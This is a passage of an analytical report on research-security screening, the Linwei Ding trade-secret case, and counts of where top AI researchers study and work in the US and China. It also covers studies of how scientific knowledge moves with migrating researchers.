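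A second university listed repeatedly on a person's own papers is much stronger evidence of a real tie than a single co-author at a military institute.

Checks of employers and co-authors both fail if the database has attached someone else's papers to the person's profile. Suppose the officer considering the invented researcher's visa sees a merged profile that includes the work of another Wang Wei, at a Chinese military university. A funder who saw the same profile might write to her university, which could clear up the mistake in a week, but the visa officer might simply refuse her. She could lose the job and might never learn that another person's papers were the reason.

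In spring 2025, US officials compared the names of about 1.3 million foreign students with an FBI crime database and got roughly 6,400 matches. Without first checking the matches, they used them to terminate thousands of the records on which students' right to stay in the country depends. One belonged to a Japanese doctoral student in computer science at Brigham Young University, whose only known legal trouble was speeding tickets and a dismissed fishing citation. The government restored the records after students filed more than a hundred lawsuits.

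That search used police data, and many matches identified the right person but concerned something trivial. With publication data, a match may also be to someone else with the same name. A funder can avoid most of the harm by treating a match as a reason to ask the applicant questions, and by showing them the papers concerned.

### How Britain and Japan screen researchers

Britain checks many foreign researchers before they apply for a visa. Its Academic Technology Approval Scheme, or ATAS, began in 2007 with postgraduate students in subjects that could help someone build weapons. In May 2021 the government extended it to researchers, including those in computer science and AI. Applicants describe their planned work and list their education, past employers, publications and referees. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

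As the scheme grew, the number of scientists and postgraduate students rejected by the Foreign Office rose from 13 in 2016 to 1,104 in 2022, according to the Guardian. Officials rarely give detailed reasons, so outsiders can't tell how many of those refusals were justified.

Japan changed its deemed-export rules in May 2022. Previously, a foreigner who had worked in Japan or lived there for six months generally counted as a resident and could receive controlled technology without a license. Now an employer or university may need a license to share such technology with a resident, including a Japanese citizen, who works under contract for a foreign government or company, gets a large part of their income from a foreign government, or acts on its instructions.

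| Rules | Who may need clearance | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| US deemed exports | Foreign nationals without a green card who would see controlled technology | Latest citizenship or permanent residence |
| British ATAS | Researchers and postgraduates from non-exempt countries in sensitive subjects | Nationality, subject and background |
| Japanese deemed exports | Anyone in Japan with certain foreign ties who would see controlled technology | Contracts, income and instructions |

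Japan's approach is better suited to part-time talent programs. It could catch a Japanese professor with a paid post in China without flagging a Chinese engineer who has settled in Japan and has no such ties. But it depends on people honestly reporting their income and contracts, which are much harder to check than a passport.

### The Linwei Ding case

The strongest recent evidence for tighter security in AI comes from a company, Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on its supercomputing data centers. He copied internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. He transferred 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

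The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer for training large models. Ding told potential investors that he could build such a machine by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. He also applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, saying he wanted to help China build computing infrastructure "on par with the international level".

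| Date | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded Google's documents to his personal account |
| June 2022 | Discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up |
| Early 2023 | Began founding his own AI company in China, Zhisuan |
| September and October 2023 | Took steps that prosecutors used as evidence of plans to work with Chinese state bodies |
| Late 2023 | Applied to the Shanghai talent plan |
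| December 2023 | Downloaded the files to his own laptop, then resigned less than two weeks later |

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled before the trial that the foreign government doesn't have to have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

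In August 2026, Judge Chhabria overturned the jury's espionage convictions and acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023. They argued that he had planned this from the beginning. Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to infer his intent in April from what he did months later. Miller (2026), in *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction*, quotes Chhabria describing the case as a rare trial in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence.

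The theft convictions stand. In June, Chhabria had found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that Ding's lawyer had told the jury Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

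Ding could have received up to ten years on each theft count, according to The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000.

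The US government continued to treat the case as a security matter, and in October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex reported that Ding was appealing his conviction at the time (*Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* concludes that the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state". That is right about the verdict, but there were still grounds for the security concern. Ding, a single employee, removed detailed plans for some of the most advanced AI infrastructure in the world, and a Chinese talent plan offered him a possible route to official support. If Zhisuan had succeeded, the Chinese government might have benefited whatever his motives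 were.

Ding applied to the talent plan months after he had finished uploading the files, so the plan probably didn't prompt the theft. Checking his publications would have been little help, because the important evidence was in Google's computer logs, his presentations to investors and his undeclared work for Chinese companies. Closer monitoring of large file transfers would have been more likely to stop him than a search for suspicious co-authors.

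### What the measures cost

Most research on the harm from these measures covers science in general or medicine, and little of it concerns AI. Nobody has a good estimate of how many thefts the prosecutions and visa bans prevented.

In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues studied departures and fear among scientists of Chinese descent in the United States. They used addresses on papers to find those who had begun their careers in the country and later left. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and departures accelerated markedly after the China Initiative began. The share who went to China also grew, from 48% to 67%.

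The team then surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had felt pressure to leave the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% said they now avoided applying for them. Yet 89% wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology.

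The departures may have other causes besides the initiative. They were already rising before 2018, when Chinese universities were offering better salaries and laboratories, and the later years include the pandemic. Because of publication delays, some people counted as leaving in 2019 or 2020 may also have decided to go before the first prosecutions. Frightened researchers may have been more likely to answer the survey, and it took place during a rise in anti-Asian hate crime, which Olsen mentioned in his speech. Even so, the bias would have to be extreme to produce a figure of 72% if only a small minority of scientists were worried.

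*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Ruixue Jia, Margaret Roberts and colleagues, 2024) used a comparison group to deal with some of these problems. It studied the NIH, which in 2018 began asking universities about scientists with possible undeclared foreign ties. By early 2023, the agency had raised concerns about 246 scientists, 103 of whom had lost their jobs, according to the journal *Science*.

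Jia and colleagues examined the papers of more than 113,000 US scientists from 2010 to 2021. They compared scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators in other countries. The two groups' output moved together until 2018, after which the scientists with collaborators in China fell behind. This suggests that the investigations had a wider effect. The gap was larger when the team took account of citations, and in fields that had relied more on NIH money and on collaboration with China.

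Only a few hundred of these scientists were ever investigated, so most of the effect must have come from people who were not investigated but changed their behavior anyway. Interviews suggest they did so out of fear. *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, reports that the scientists Jia's team interviewed said the investigations had made them reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions.

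The comparison rules out causes that affected all international collaboration equally, but not causes specific to China. China closed its borders for longer than most countries during the pandemic, which would have disrupted joint work in 2020 and 2021. In 2020 its science ministry also encouraged researchers to publish more in Chinese journals. Either could account for part of the gap in the later years, but not for a decline that began in 2019. Defenders of the investigations could also argue that some of the lost collaborations deserved to end.

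*Building a Wall Around Science* (Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the tensions have also affected where students go. It uses CVs and publication records to compare ethnically Chinese researchers with others. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16% less likely to attend a US doctoral program, and those who did became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many chose another English-speaking country rather than China. The output of ethnically Chinese scientists already in the United States fell by 2% to 6%. The study period ended before the pandemic and the 2020 proclamation, so neither can explain the change in where students went.

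AlShebli and colleagues examined about 5.4 million AI papers and 363,000 AI scientists from 2000 to 2021. They counted someone as an AI scientist if the person had written at least three papers, most of them on AI. They then looked at what happened to collaboration after a scientist moved between the United States and China.

One study matched each scientist who had moved abroad with scientists in the new country who had not moved but had similar career length, output and citations. Among scientists who had moved from the United States to China, 54% of later papers had a US-based co-author, compared with 3% for their matches. For those who had moved from China to the United States, the figures for China-based co-authors were 42% and 1%. Restrictions that discourage such moves would therefore probably reduce collaboration, although people who move may already have been more inclined to work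 across borders.

Merged profiles could exaggerate this result, because they create false movers who seem to keep working with colleagues in the old country. AlShebli and colleagues excluded people who listed addresses in both countries at once. This removes some false movers, but not those whose papers from one country happen to come before their papers from the other.

They also matched joint US-Chinese papers with papers that each country produced without the other, and found that the joint papers were cited more in their first two years. They concluded that science could benefit if the two countries encouraged collaboration instead of suppressing it. But strong researchers may choose strong partners abroad, and a joint paper has a ready audience in two countries. Either would raise its citations even if the collaboration had not improved the research.

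A security official could accept the result and still object to joint projects, because citations measure how much other researchers in any country use a paper. A project can be good for science and still reduce the United States' lead if the Chinese laboratory learns more from it than its American partner does.

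## Counting where top AI researchers come from and work, 2019 to 2026

Whether the United States still leads China in AI researchers depends partly on how one counts them. The longest-running count tracks researchers who publish papers at NeurIPS. In 2025, more of them worked in China than in the United States, whereas three years earlier more had worked in the United States. Even so, the same count showed a net loss of 1,729 researchers for China and a net gain of 2,145 for the United States.

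### Three counts of one conference

The series began at MacroPolo, a Paulson Institute think tank that closed in 2025. Its early estimates were rough. For the 2018 conference, MacroPolo (2019) looked up 69 of the 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames and extrapolated from them. MacroPolo's *China's AI Talent Base Is Growing, and then Leaving* (2019) covered ten years of the conference. It estimated that about 2,800 of 15,616 authors had earned their first degree in China, and that around three quarters of those worked abroad. Its estimate that about 1,700 worked in the United States had a margin of error of ±23%.

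The first full count, MacroPolo's *America’s Got AI Talent* (2020), used the 2019 conference. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) describes how the MacroPolo team picked 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and looked up all 675 authors on LinkedIn and on personal or university websites. The team recorded each author's first degree, graduate study and current employer. US institutions employed 59% of the authors, Chinese institutions 11% and European ones 10%.

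MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the count for the 2022 conference. The share of authors with a first degree from China had risen from 29% to 47%. About 18% had one from the United States, according to The New York Times' *In One Key A.I. Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*. Most authors still worked in the United States, but researchers of all origins had become less likely to work abroad.

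After MacroPolo closed, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang of Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, continued the series. The endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers the 2025 conference, which had 25,677 authors. Earlier editions relied on small random samples, but this one used AI tools to process the careers of 10,280 authors, a figure from Ifeng's summary (2026) of Ma's Washington Post article.

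Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories came from OpenReview, where researchers enter their own. The study included authors with a full history from first degree to current employer, and people checked the results. Self-maintained profiles avoid most confusion between people who share a name.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
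| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| Authors in the sample | 675 | A small random sample | 10,280 |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% (or 42%) | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% (or 28%) | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46% (or 47%) | 57% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | About 18% | 13% |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 34% (or 37%) | 57% | 69% |

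The table gives two figures where published accounts of the same conference differ. "Origin" means the country where a person earned their first degree, both here and in the counts.

These shares are from a conference that more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, the number working in the United States rose by about 60%, even though their share fell, and the number working in China more than tripled.

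### How China can lead and still have a net loss

In the 2025 figures, 57 of every 100 authors had taken their first degree in China. China's retention rate, the share of those authors who worked in China, was 69%, or about 39 of the 57. In total, 41 of every 100 authors worked in China, so only about two of those 41 had taken their first degree elsewhere.

Another 13 of every 100 authors took their first degree in the United States, and 89% of them stayed to work there. Those who stayed account for about 12 of the 34 authors per 100 who work in the United States. The other 22, or roughly two thirds, came from abroad. China has the larger total because it educates so many of these researchers, while the United States depends much more on immigration.

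The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* reports that 40.6% of the top AI researchers sampled work in China and 34.2% in the United States. In a sample of 10,280, that is about 4,174 and 3,516 people, respectively.

- For China, 4,174 people plus the net loss of 1,729 makes 5,903, which is 57% of the sample.
- For the United States, 3,516 people minus the net gain of 2,145 makes 1,371, which is 13% of the sample.

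These are the shares who took their first degree in each country, so the net figure is the number of people working in a country minus the number who took their first degree there. The Carnegie Endowment says the gain and loss happened "in 2025", but they can't be counts of people who moved that year, because someone who left Beijing for California in 2005 adds as much to China's loss as someone who left in 2024.

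China's share of the workforce rose from about 26% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. About half of the rise occurred because a larger share of authors were of Chinese origin, and the other half because a larger share of that group worked in China. In 2022, 46% of authors were of Chinese origin, and 57% of those worked in China. If only the Chinese-origin share had grown, to its 2025 level of 57%, China's share of the workforce would have been about 32%.

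The US share also fell partly because the proportion of authors with a US first degree dropped from about 18% to 13%. Around nine in ten of these authors stay in the US, so this drop alone would account for four or five of the 12 points the US lost, even if researchers were no more likely to leave than before.

The number of graduates helps explain the difference in origin. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, compared with 500,000 in the United States, according to Ifeng. The Carnegie Endowment suggests that retention rose because jobs in China's AI industry have become easier to find and US visas harder to get. Ma called this both a push and a pull and described China's AI industry as "formidable", according to The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026). Both explanations are plausible, but a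 count of where people work can't show how much each contributed.

### What the ratio of 30 to 1 compares

The Straits Times reported that in the 2025 count, for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States, only one in China had "made the opposite journey". This ratio is easily misread to mean that one Chinese researcher returns for every 30 who go to the United States.

The ratio compares researchers of Chinese origin who work in the United States with researchers of US origin who work in China. It excludes returnees, who studied or worked abroad and then went back to their country of origin. Someone with a first degree from Beijing, a doctorate from Stanford and a job in Shanghai counts as a Chinese-origin researcher in China, as does a colleague who never left. China's retention rate of 69% includes both.

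The invented researcher with six papers would be one of the 30, because she earned her first degree in Beijing and works in California. If she moved back to Beijing, she would drop out of the 30 but would not be added to the 1. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Boston and then took a job in Shanghai would be added to the 1, although most people would consider that a return home.

The 30-to-1 ratio also compares a large group with a very small one. Nikkei Asia reported that Chinese universities had educated 38% of the top AI researchers who worked for US organizations in 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment found that this share had risen by four percentage points. On that basis, the 2025 sample included about 1,480 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States, and the ratio implies about 50 US-origin researchers in China.

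The ratio in 2022 was 46 to 1. The change since then is weak evidence that Americans are starting to move to China, because the 2022 figure must be based on very few people and chance could explain much of the difference. A sample of 1,000 authors would have included about 176 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States and only four US-origin researchers in China. One more US-origin researcher in China would have made the ratio 35 to 1, and one fewer would have made it 59 to 1.

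### What happened to 100 researchers

Finding out how many Chinese researchers leave the United States requires following the same people over time. The 2019 sample included 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked or studied at US institutions, and in 2025 Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where each had gone.

Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and six were finishing doctorates or held postdoctoral posts. The ten who went to China included two start-up founders, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors at top universities. One founder was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot, so the loss may be more serious than it looks from the count alone.

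Sheehan and Zhuang classified institutions by the location of their headquarters, so a researcher who moved from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would still count as being at a US institution. The sample is also small. If 10 people in a random sample of 100 left for China, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 18%. But even 18% would be far from a mass return, and the result agrees with the 2019 count, in which 88% of Chinese researchers who had finished graduate school in the United States stayed there to work.

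Yu Xie, Xihong Lin and colleagues found that departures of scientists of Chinese descent rose sharply over roughly the same period. They counted how many people left each year across all fields, and the rising number could still be a small share of a large group. AI researchers may also have had better reasons to stay than chemists or biologists.

Sheehan and Zhuang also saw signs that fewer of China's best AI researchers were choosing to come to the United States. This can happen even if nearly everyone who comes stays. Suppose that 1,000 Chinese AI researchers work in the United States and 2% leave each year, roughly the rate at which the 100 left. The group grows by 80 in a year if 100 newcomers arrive, but shrinks by ten if only ten do. In both cases 98% of the original group stayed, so following only those 1,000 people would not reveal the difference.

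The evidence that fewer Chinese researchers are coming to the United States is weaker than the evidence that those who come stay. The share of Chinese-origin authors at US institutions fell from 56% in 2019 to probably about 25% in 2025, based on the estimate of 1,480 people above, but the total number of Chinese-origin authors grew enormously over the same period. Chinese-origin researchers in the United States made up 15% of all NeurIPS authors in 2019 and about 14% in 2025, when the conference was four times as large. The United States has attracted a smaller share of China's researchers, but the NeurIPS counts don't show that the number who come has fallen.

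The counts also don't show when researchers arrived. Someone who came to the United States as a student in 2012 and published at NeurIPS in 2025 is counted the same way as someone who came in 2023. Visa records or doctoral enrollments would be better evidence on recent arrivals, and the study by Robert Flynn, Britta Glennon and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese students were becoming less likely to choose a US doctoral program even before the pandemic.

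### Weaknesses of the sample

The 2025 sample of 10,280 people is 15 times as large as the 2019 sample, so it has much less random error. In 2019, a share close to half could have been off by about four percentage points, and probably by more, because the team sampled whole papers and co-authors often work at the same place. For a random sample of the 2025 size, the error would be about one point.

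The Carnegie Endowment did not choose the researchers in its sample at random. If people with full histories on OpenReview are more likely to work in China than people with gaps, the count overstates China's share. The sample has about 660 more people in China than in the United States, but it leaves out some 15,400 authors. If the US share of those missing authors were just over four percentage points higher than the Chinese share, the two countries would have equal numbers overall. China's lead in 2025 is therefore less certain than its rise since 2019, which is too large for a bias of this size to explain.

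The figures for 2022 are uncertain too. The Carnegie Endowment puts the US share that year at 46%, while Sheehan and Zhuang give 42%. The US share fell 12 points by 2025 if measured from the higher figure, and eight if measured from the lower. Different rules for multinational companies could produce such a gap. In 2019, MacroPolo used headquarters to decide who worked at a US institution, but used physical location to count Chinese-origin researchers in China. Under those rules, a Chinese-origin researcher at Microsoft in Beijing could be counted as working at a US institution in one result and in China in another.

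The meaning of "top" has also shifted. MacroPolo treated NeurIPS authors as roughly the top 20% of AI researchers because the conference accepts 20% to 25% of submissions, although an acceptance rate describes submitted papers rather than all researchers in the field. As the conference grew, so did the group counted as elite. Many of the newcomers may be good but not exceptional, and if they are more likely to work in China than earlier members were, China's share would rise even if the very best researchers had not moved.

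MacroPolo also found that in 2022 the United States was still by far the leading place to work for a narrower group, about the top 2%. There is no agreement on which of the two groups matters more for progress in AI, though the answer would help a government decide whether to worry about losing its lead.

Counting authors also gives every name on a paper the same weight, so a student who ran a few experiments counts as much as the person who had the idea. If 100 papers from China have six authors each and 100 from the United States have four each, China has 60% of the authors but half of the papers.

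A single conference can't represent the whole field. MacroPolo acknowledged in 2019 that a fuller picture would need data on citations, other conferences and machine-learning contests. The Carnegie Endowment kept to NeurIPS so that it could compare results over time. That makes the data useful for studying trends, but less useful to a government that wants to know how many AI researchers it has.

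The most serious problem is that some of the strongest AI companies publish little of their work. Education Research Report's *Universities Are Struggling to Keep AI Talent* (2026) summarizes a study that linked publications to US Census employment data for 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. Researchers who moved to industry published less and patented more, and industry increasingly attracted younger and foreign-born people. The top 1% of industry scientists by publication record earned $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics.

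When one of these researchers joins a company and stops publishing, the NeurIPS count loses a US-based author, just as it would if that person had moved to Beijing. At least some of the 41 company employees whom Sheehan and Zhuang found in the United States have probably dropped out of the count this way. The same thing happens in China, but the undercount is probably larger in the United States, where the companies that publish least employ many of the leading researchers.

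The origins of NeurIPS authors may also be a poor guide to who works at companies such as OpenAI and Meta. The Economist found that 15% of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, according to Ifeng, while about 42% of NeurIPS authors in the United States had a first degree from China. But a leaked list suggested that half of the original team at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Studies of the researchers behind models from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company, provide a similar check for China.

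Using the country of a researcher's first degree as their origin can also distort a count, because it classifies Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States as American. If more Chinese families send their children to college there, the US-origin share rises even if the mix of nationalities stays the same.

### Other counts

The Economist counted NeurIPS authors itself, and its results mostly agree with Carnegie's. Its article *China is winning the AI talent race* reports that in 2025, for the first time, more papers had lead authors based in China than in either the United States or Europe. Counting lead authors removes the advantage of large teams, so this supports the finding that China has moved ahead.

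The two counts differ on how many authors started out in China. The Economist found that 51% had in 2025, up from 29% in 2019, according to Ifeng, compared with Carnegie's 57%. If 51% is right and 69% of them stayed, those who stayed would make up about 35% of all authors. Adding the 2% of all authors who came to China from elsewhere would give China about 37%, a much smaller lead over the US share of 34%. The difference may come from the choice of authors, or from people whose histories Carnegie left out. Nine of the ten universities that educated the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% of authors and MIT, the leading US university, for 1%.

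*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) analyzed the institutions listed on every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, rather than a sample, and identified Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the three main hubs. Because these institutions only show where research takes place, finding out where the researchers came from requires their career histories.

China's lead is much larger in counts that include less prominent researchers. Digital Science counted 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to Ifeng. That is 3.6 researchers in China for each one in the United States, compared with 1.2 among NeurIPS authors. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* adds that China has more than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Errors in a publication database's author profiles can also distort counts based on it.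 China's total would be too high if the database split individual Chinese researchers across several profiles, and too low if it merged people with the same name.

A study of AI publications from 2015 to 2024, by a United Nations industrial development office and the company Dongbi, found China closing in on the United States but still behind, according to TMTPost's *China Narrows AI Talent Gap With U.S. as Research Enters Engineering Phase* (2025). The long time window helps the United States because it includes years when the country was far ahead. A count based on one conference reacts faster to change, but also to anything unusual about that year's authors.

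The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, measures a broader group, the AI workforce, which it defines as people with skills in statistics, computer science and machine learning who could develop and maintain AI systems. It uses online job advertisements to estimate how much each occupation requires these skills, then combines those estimates with survey data on how many people work in each occupation. Like other counts based on jobs, this one includes engineers who have never published but can't be used to identify the best of them. The estimates also don't show which of the two countries has more AI workers, because China is not an OECD member.

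The consulting firm BCG (2026) tracked 221 million people with at least a bachelor's degree, in every profession, and found the United States extending its lead. This doesn't contradict the NeurIPS results, because BCG studied how skilled people move between countries, and attracting foreigners is also the United States' greatest strength in the NeurIPS counts.

Europe looks weak in the NeurIPS data. It retained 60% of its own researchers in 2025, compared with 77% in South Korea, and ETH Zurich and Oxford both fell out of the ranking of top institutions, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But Europe had become slightly more attractive as a place to work since 2022. South Korea's KAIST rose 12 places to third, behind Peking University and Tsinghua, and the National University of Singapore climbed from 25th to 13th. India's share of top researchers fell by two points, and no Indian institution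 made the ranking.

Parts of Europe look better in data on job histories. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* describes a report by the think tank Interface that used data from Revelio Labs. Separate Revelio data on all technology workers showed slightly more people moving from the United States to Europe than the other way. Moves had fallen in both directions, but more steeply toward the United States. A region can therefore start to gain workers without attracting more of them, because fewer of its own people leave.

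## Whether AI capability moves with researchers

Governments count AI researchers largely because they assume that a country's ability to build AI depends on who works there. The Carnegie Endowment describes the contest between American and Chinese models as "essentially a proxy competition for talent". If so, a researcher who leaves California for Beijing takes some of the ability to build AI along. Economists have tested this idea on chemists, life scientists and mathematicians, with mixed results. There is less evidence on AI researchers, and much of it comes from one Chinese company, DeepSeek.

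### What a recruit knows that a paper leaves out

Much of the concern is about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pass on by working together but don't record in papers. Suppose the invented researcher's team saw 11 designs for its unpublished internal system fail before the 12th worked. A rival that hired her could avoid most of those failures, even if she took no files. Her NeurIPS papers would add much less, because the rival could already read them.

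Tacit knowledge is hard to measure because nobody writes it down, so economists look at how other people's work changes when a scientist arrives or leaves. They need moves that had little to do with the destination's prospects, because a chemist who joins the fastest-growing field in the country will appear to have caused its growth.

### Chemists who fled the Nazis

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. It extended the order to Austria after annexing it in 1938. Of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) measured how their arrival affected American inventors.

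The study covered 166 patent categories in which German or Austrian chemists had obtained US patents between 1920 and 1970. Émigrés to the United States had patented in 60 of them. Moser and colleagues compared these with the remaining 106, where only other German or Austrian chemists had patented. They excluded the émigrés' own patents to measure the effect on everyone else.

| Average patents by US inventors, per field and year | Before the dismissals | After | Change |
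|---|---|---|---|
| 60 émigré fields | 149.3 | 287.3 | +138.0 |
| 106 comparison fields | 218.4 | 248.6 | +30.2 |

Patenting rose by about 108 more patents in the émigré fields than in the others. After adjusting for differences such as the age of each field and the amount of foreign patenting, Moser and colleagues estimated the effect at 75 extra patents per field per year, or 31% of the average in the comparison fields.

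The émigrés might still have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Moser and colleagues therefore predicted the émigrés' American fields from the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they could not have been planning American careers. This raised the estimate to 71%. One explanation is that antisemitism kept Jewish chemists out of the most promising American fields, in which case the simpler comparison understates their effect.

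Neither figure is precise. Only 13 of the 26 émigrés held US patents, so the study rests on a small group. When Moser and colleagues accounted for each field's earlier growth trend, many of the single-year estimates became too uncertain to distinguish from zero, although the estimates together still pointed to an effect.

The study also suggests how the knowledge spread. The growth came from new people, most of whom had never patented in any of the 166 fields. American inventors who already worked in these fields did not become more productive. The émigrés' co-inventors also became more active, as did the co-inventors of those co-inventors. The effect was largest in the 1950s and early 1960s, about 20 years after the first dismissals. A government that judged a talent program by its recruits' own papers over five years would therefore miss much of this kind of benefit.

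### Star scientists and Soviet mathematicians

*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) is a study of American life scientists that follows individual papers and patents rather than whole fields. It traces the careers of 9,483 leading researchers through CVs and other biographical records, which avoids most confusion between people with the same name. Of these researchers, 2,894 moved to another US university or research institution at least 50 miles away between 1975 and 2004.

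Azoulay and colleagues looked at papers the scientists had published before moving. They paired each paper with one from the same journal and year that had a similar citation history and was written by a leading scientist who did not move. Because the papers were already in print, a later difference in citations could not come from better work at the new institution.

After a researcher moved, scientists near the new institution cited each of the researcher's old papers about 0.07 times a year more than they otherwise would have. Most papers receive few citations from any one place, so this increase is large in relative terms. By the end of the period, the movers' old papers had more than twice as many citations near the new institution as the matched papers had in a similarly distant place. Scientists near the old institution did not cite the papers any less, so in academic science the destination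 gained at little loss to the origin.

After a scientist moved, however, new patents from the area they had left cited each of their earlier patents about 0.12 fewer times a year. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that companies may need to talk with a scientist to turn research into a product, whereas other academics can work from the paper. But the decline seems to have begun almost four years before the move, so some scientists may have left because local companies had already lost interest.

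The gain at the destination was larger for papers published from 1995 onward (0.16 citations a year) than for older ones (0.05). Other things changed over the same period, so this is only weak evidence against the idea that easy access to papers over the internet has made a scientist's location less important.

This study left out scientists who moved abroad or into industry, the moves that cause the most concern in AI. The collapse of the Soviet Union is a better test of migration between countries. *Immigration and Ideas* (2015) found that Russian scientists' Soviet-era work gained citations, compared with matched papers, once the scientists had moved to the United States. The effect was strongest for influential papers and for those already available to American scientists. The immigrants seem to have drawn attention to available work that had been overlooked.

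In *How High-Skill Immigration Affects Science*, Borjas and Doran found little evidence that scientists already in the United States became more productive after Soviet scientists arrived. They had earlier found that American mathematicians published less in the fields where Soviet émigrés were active. The Americans may have had to compete with the émigrés for journal space and other resources that could not grow quickly.

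This conflicts with the chemistry results less than it seems to. Established American chemists did not become more productive either, and the gains came from people who entered the émigrés' fields. Newcomers can enter a field if it has money and jobs for them. AI has had plenty of both, so it probably resembles chemistry in the 1940s more than mathematics in the 1990s.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

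Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, is an early example of how AI knowledge could spread in China through an American employer. The laboratory gave fellowships to doctoral students at Chinese universities. MacroPolo's *The Talent* found that nearly half of the 2009 and 2010 fellows had worked overseas after graduating. Some former fellows founded some of China's top AI start-ups or led research at its largest technology companies and at universities, while others took leading roles at American companies.

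A student could learn how a leading American company did AI research and then take that experience to a Chinese employer without leaving Beijing. A count of moves between countries would not include this.

Microsoft chose promising students as fellows, and many of them would probably have done well anyway, so their success doesn't show how much the laboratory taught them. To measure the laboratory's effect, someone would have to compare the fellows with similar students who narrowly missed a fellowship.

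### Yang Zhilin and other returnees

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot, graduated from Tsinghua in 2015. As a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, he was lead author of widely cited papers with some of the best-known researchers in the field. According to Sheehan and Zhuang, Moonshot has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the best that anyone can download.

Yang is a good example of why a few departures can matter. The five professors in the same sample of 100 who left for China are another, since each could train dozens of students. If AI works the way chemistry did, those students may eventually matter more than the professors' own research.

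It is harder to establish what Yang's time in the United States contributed. Chinese engineers could read his papers wherever he lived. The research experience and contacts he gained at Carnegie Mellon were more difficult to replace. But he was already an outstanding student when he left Tsinghua, and he might have founded a successful company without a foreign degree.

Many American start-ups now build on Moonshot's Kimi and other Chinese models, which they can download without hiring anyone from the companies that made them.

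Liu (2026), in *The returnees*, reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China, as Yang did. The number leaving can rise while the US retention rate stays high, as with departures across all fields.

### The people behind DeepSeek

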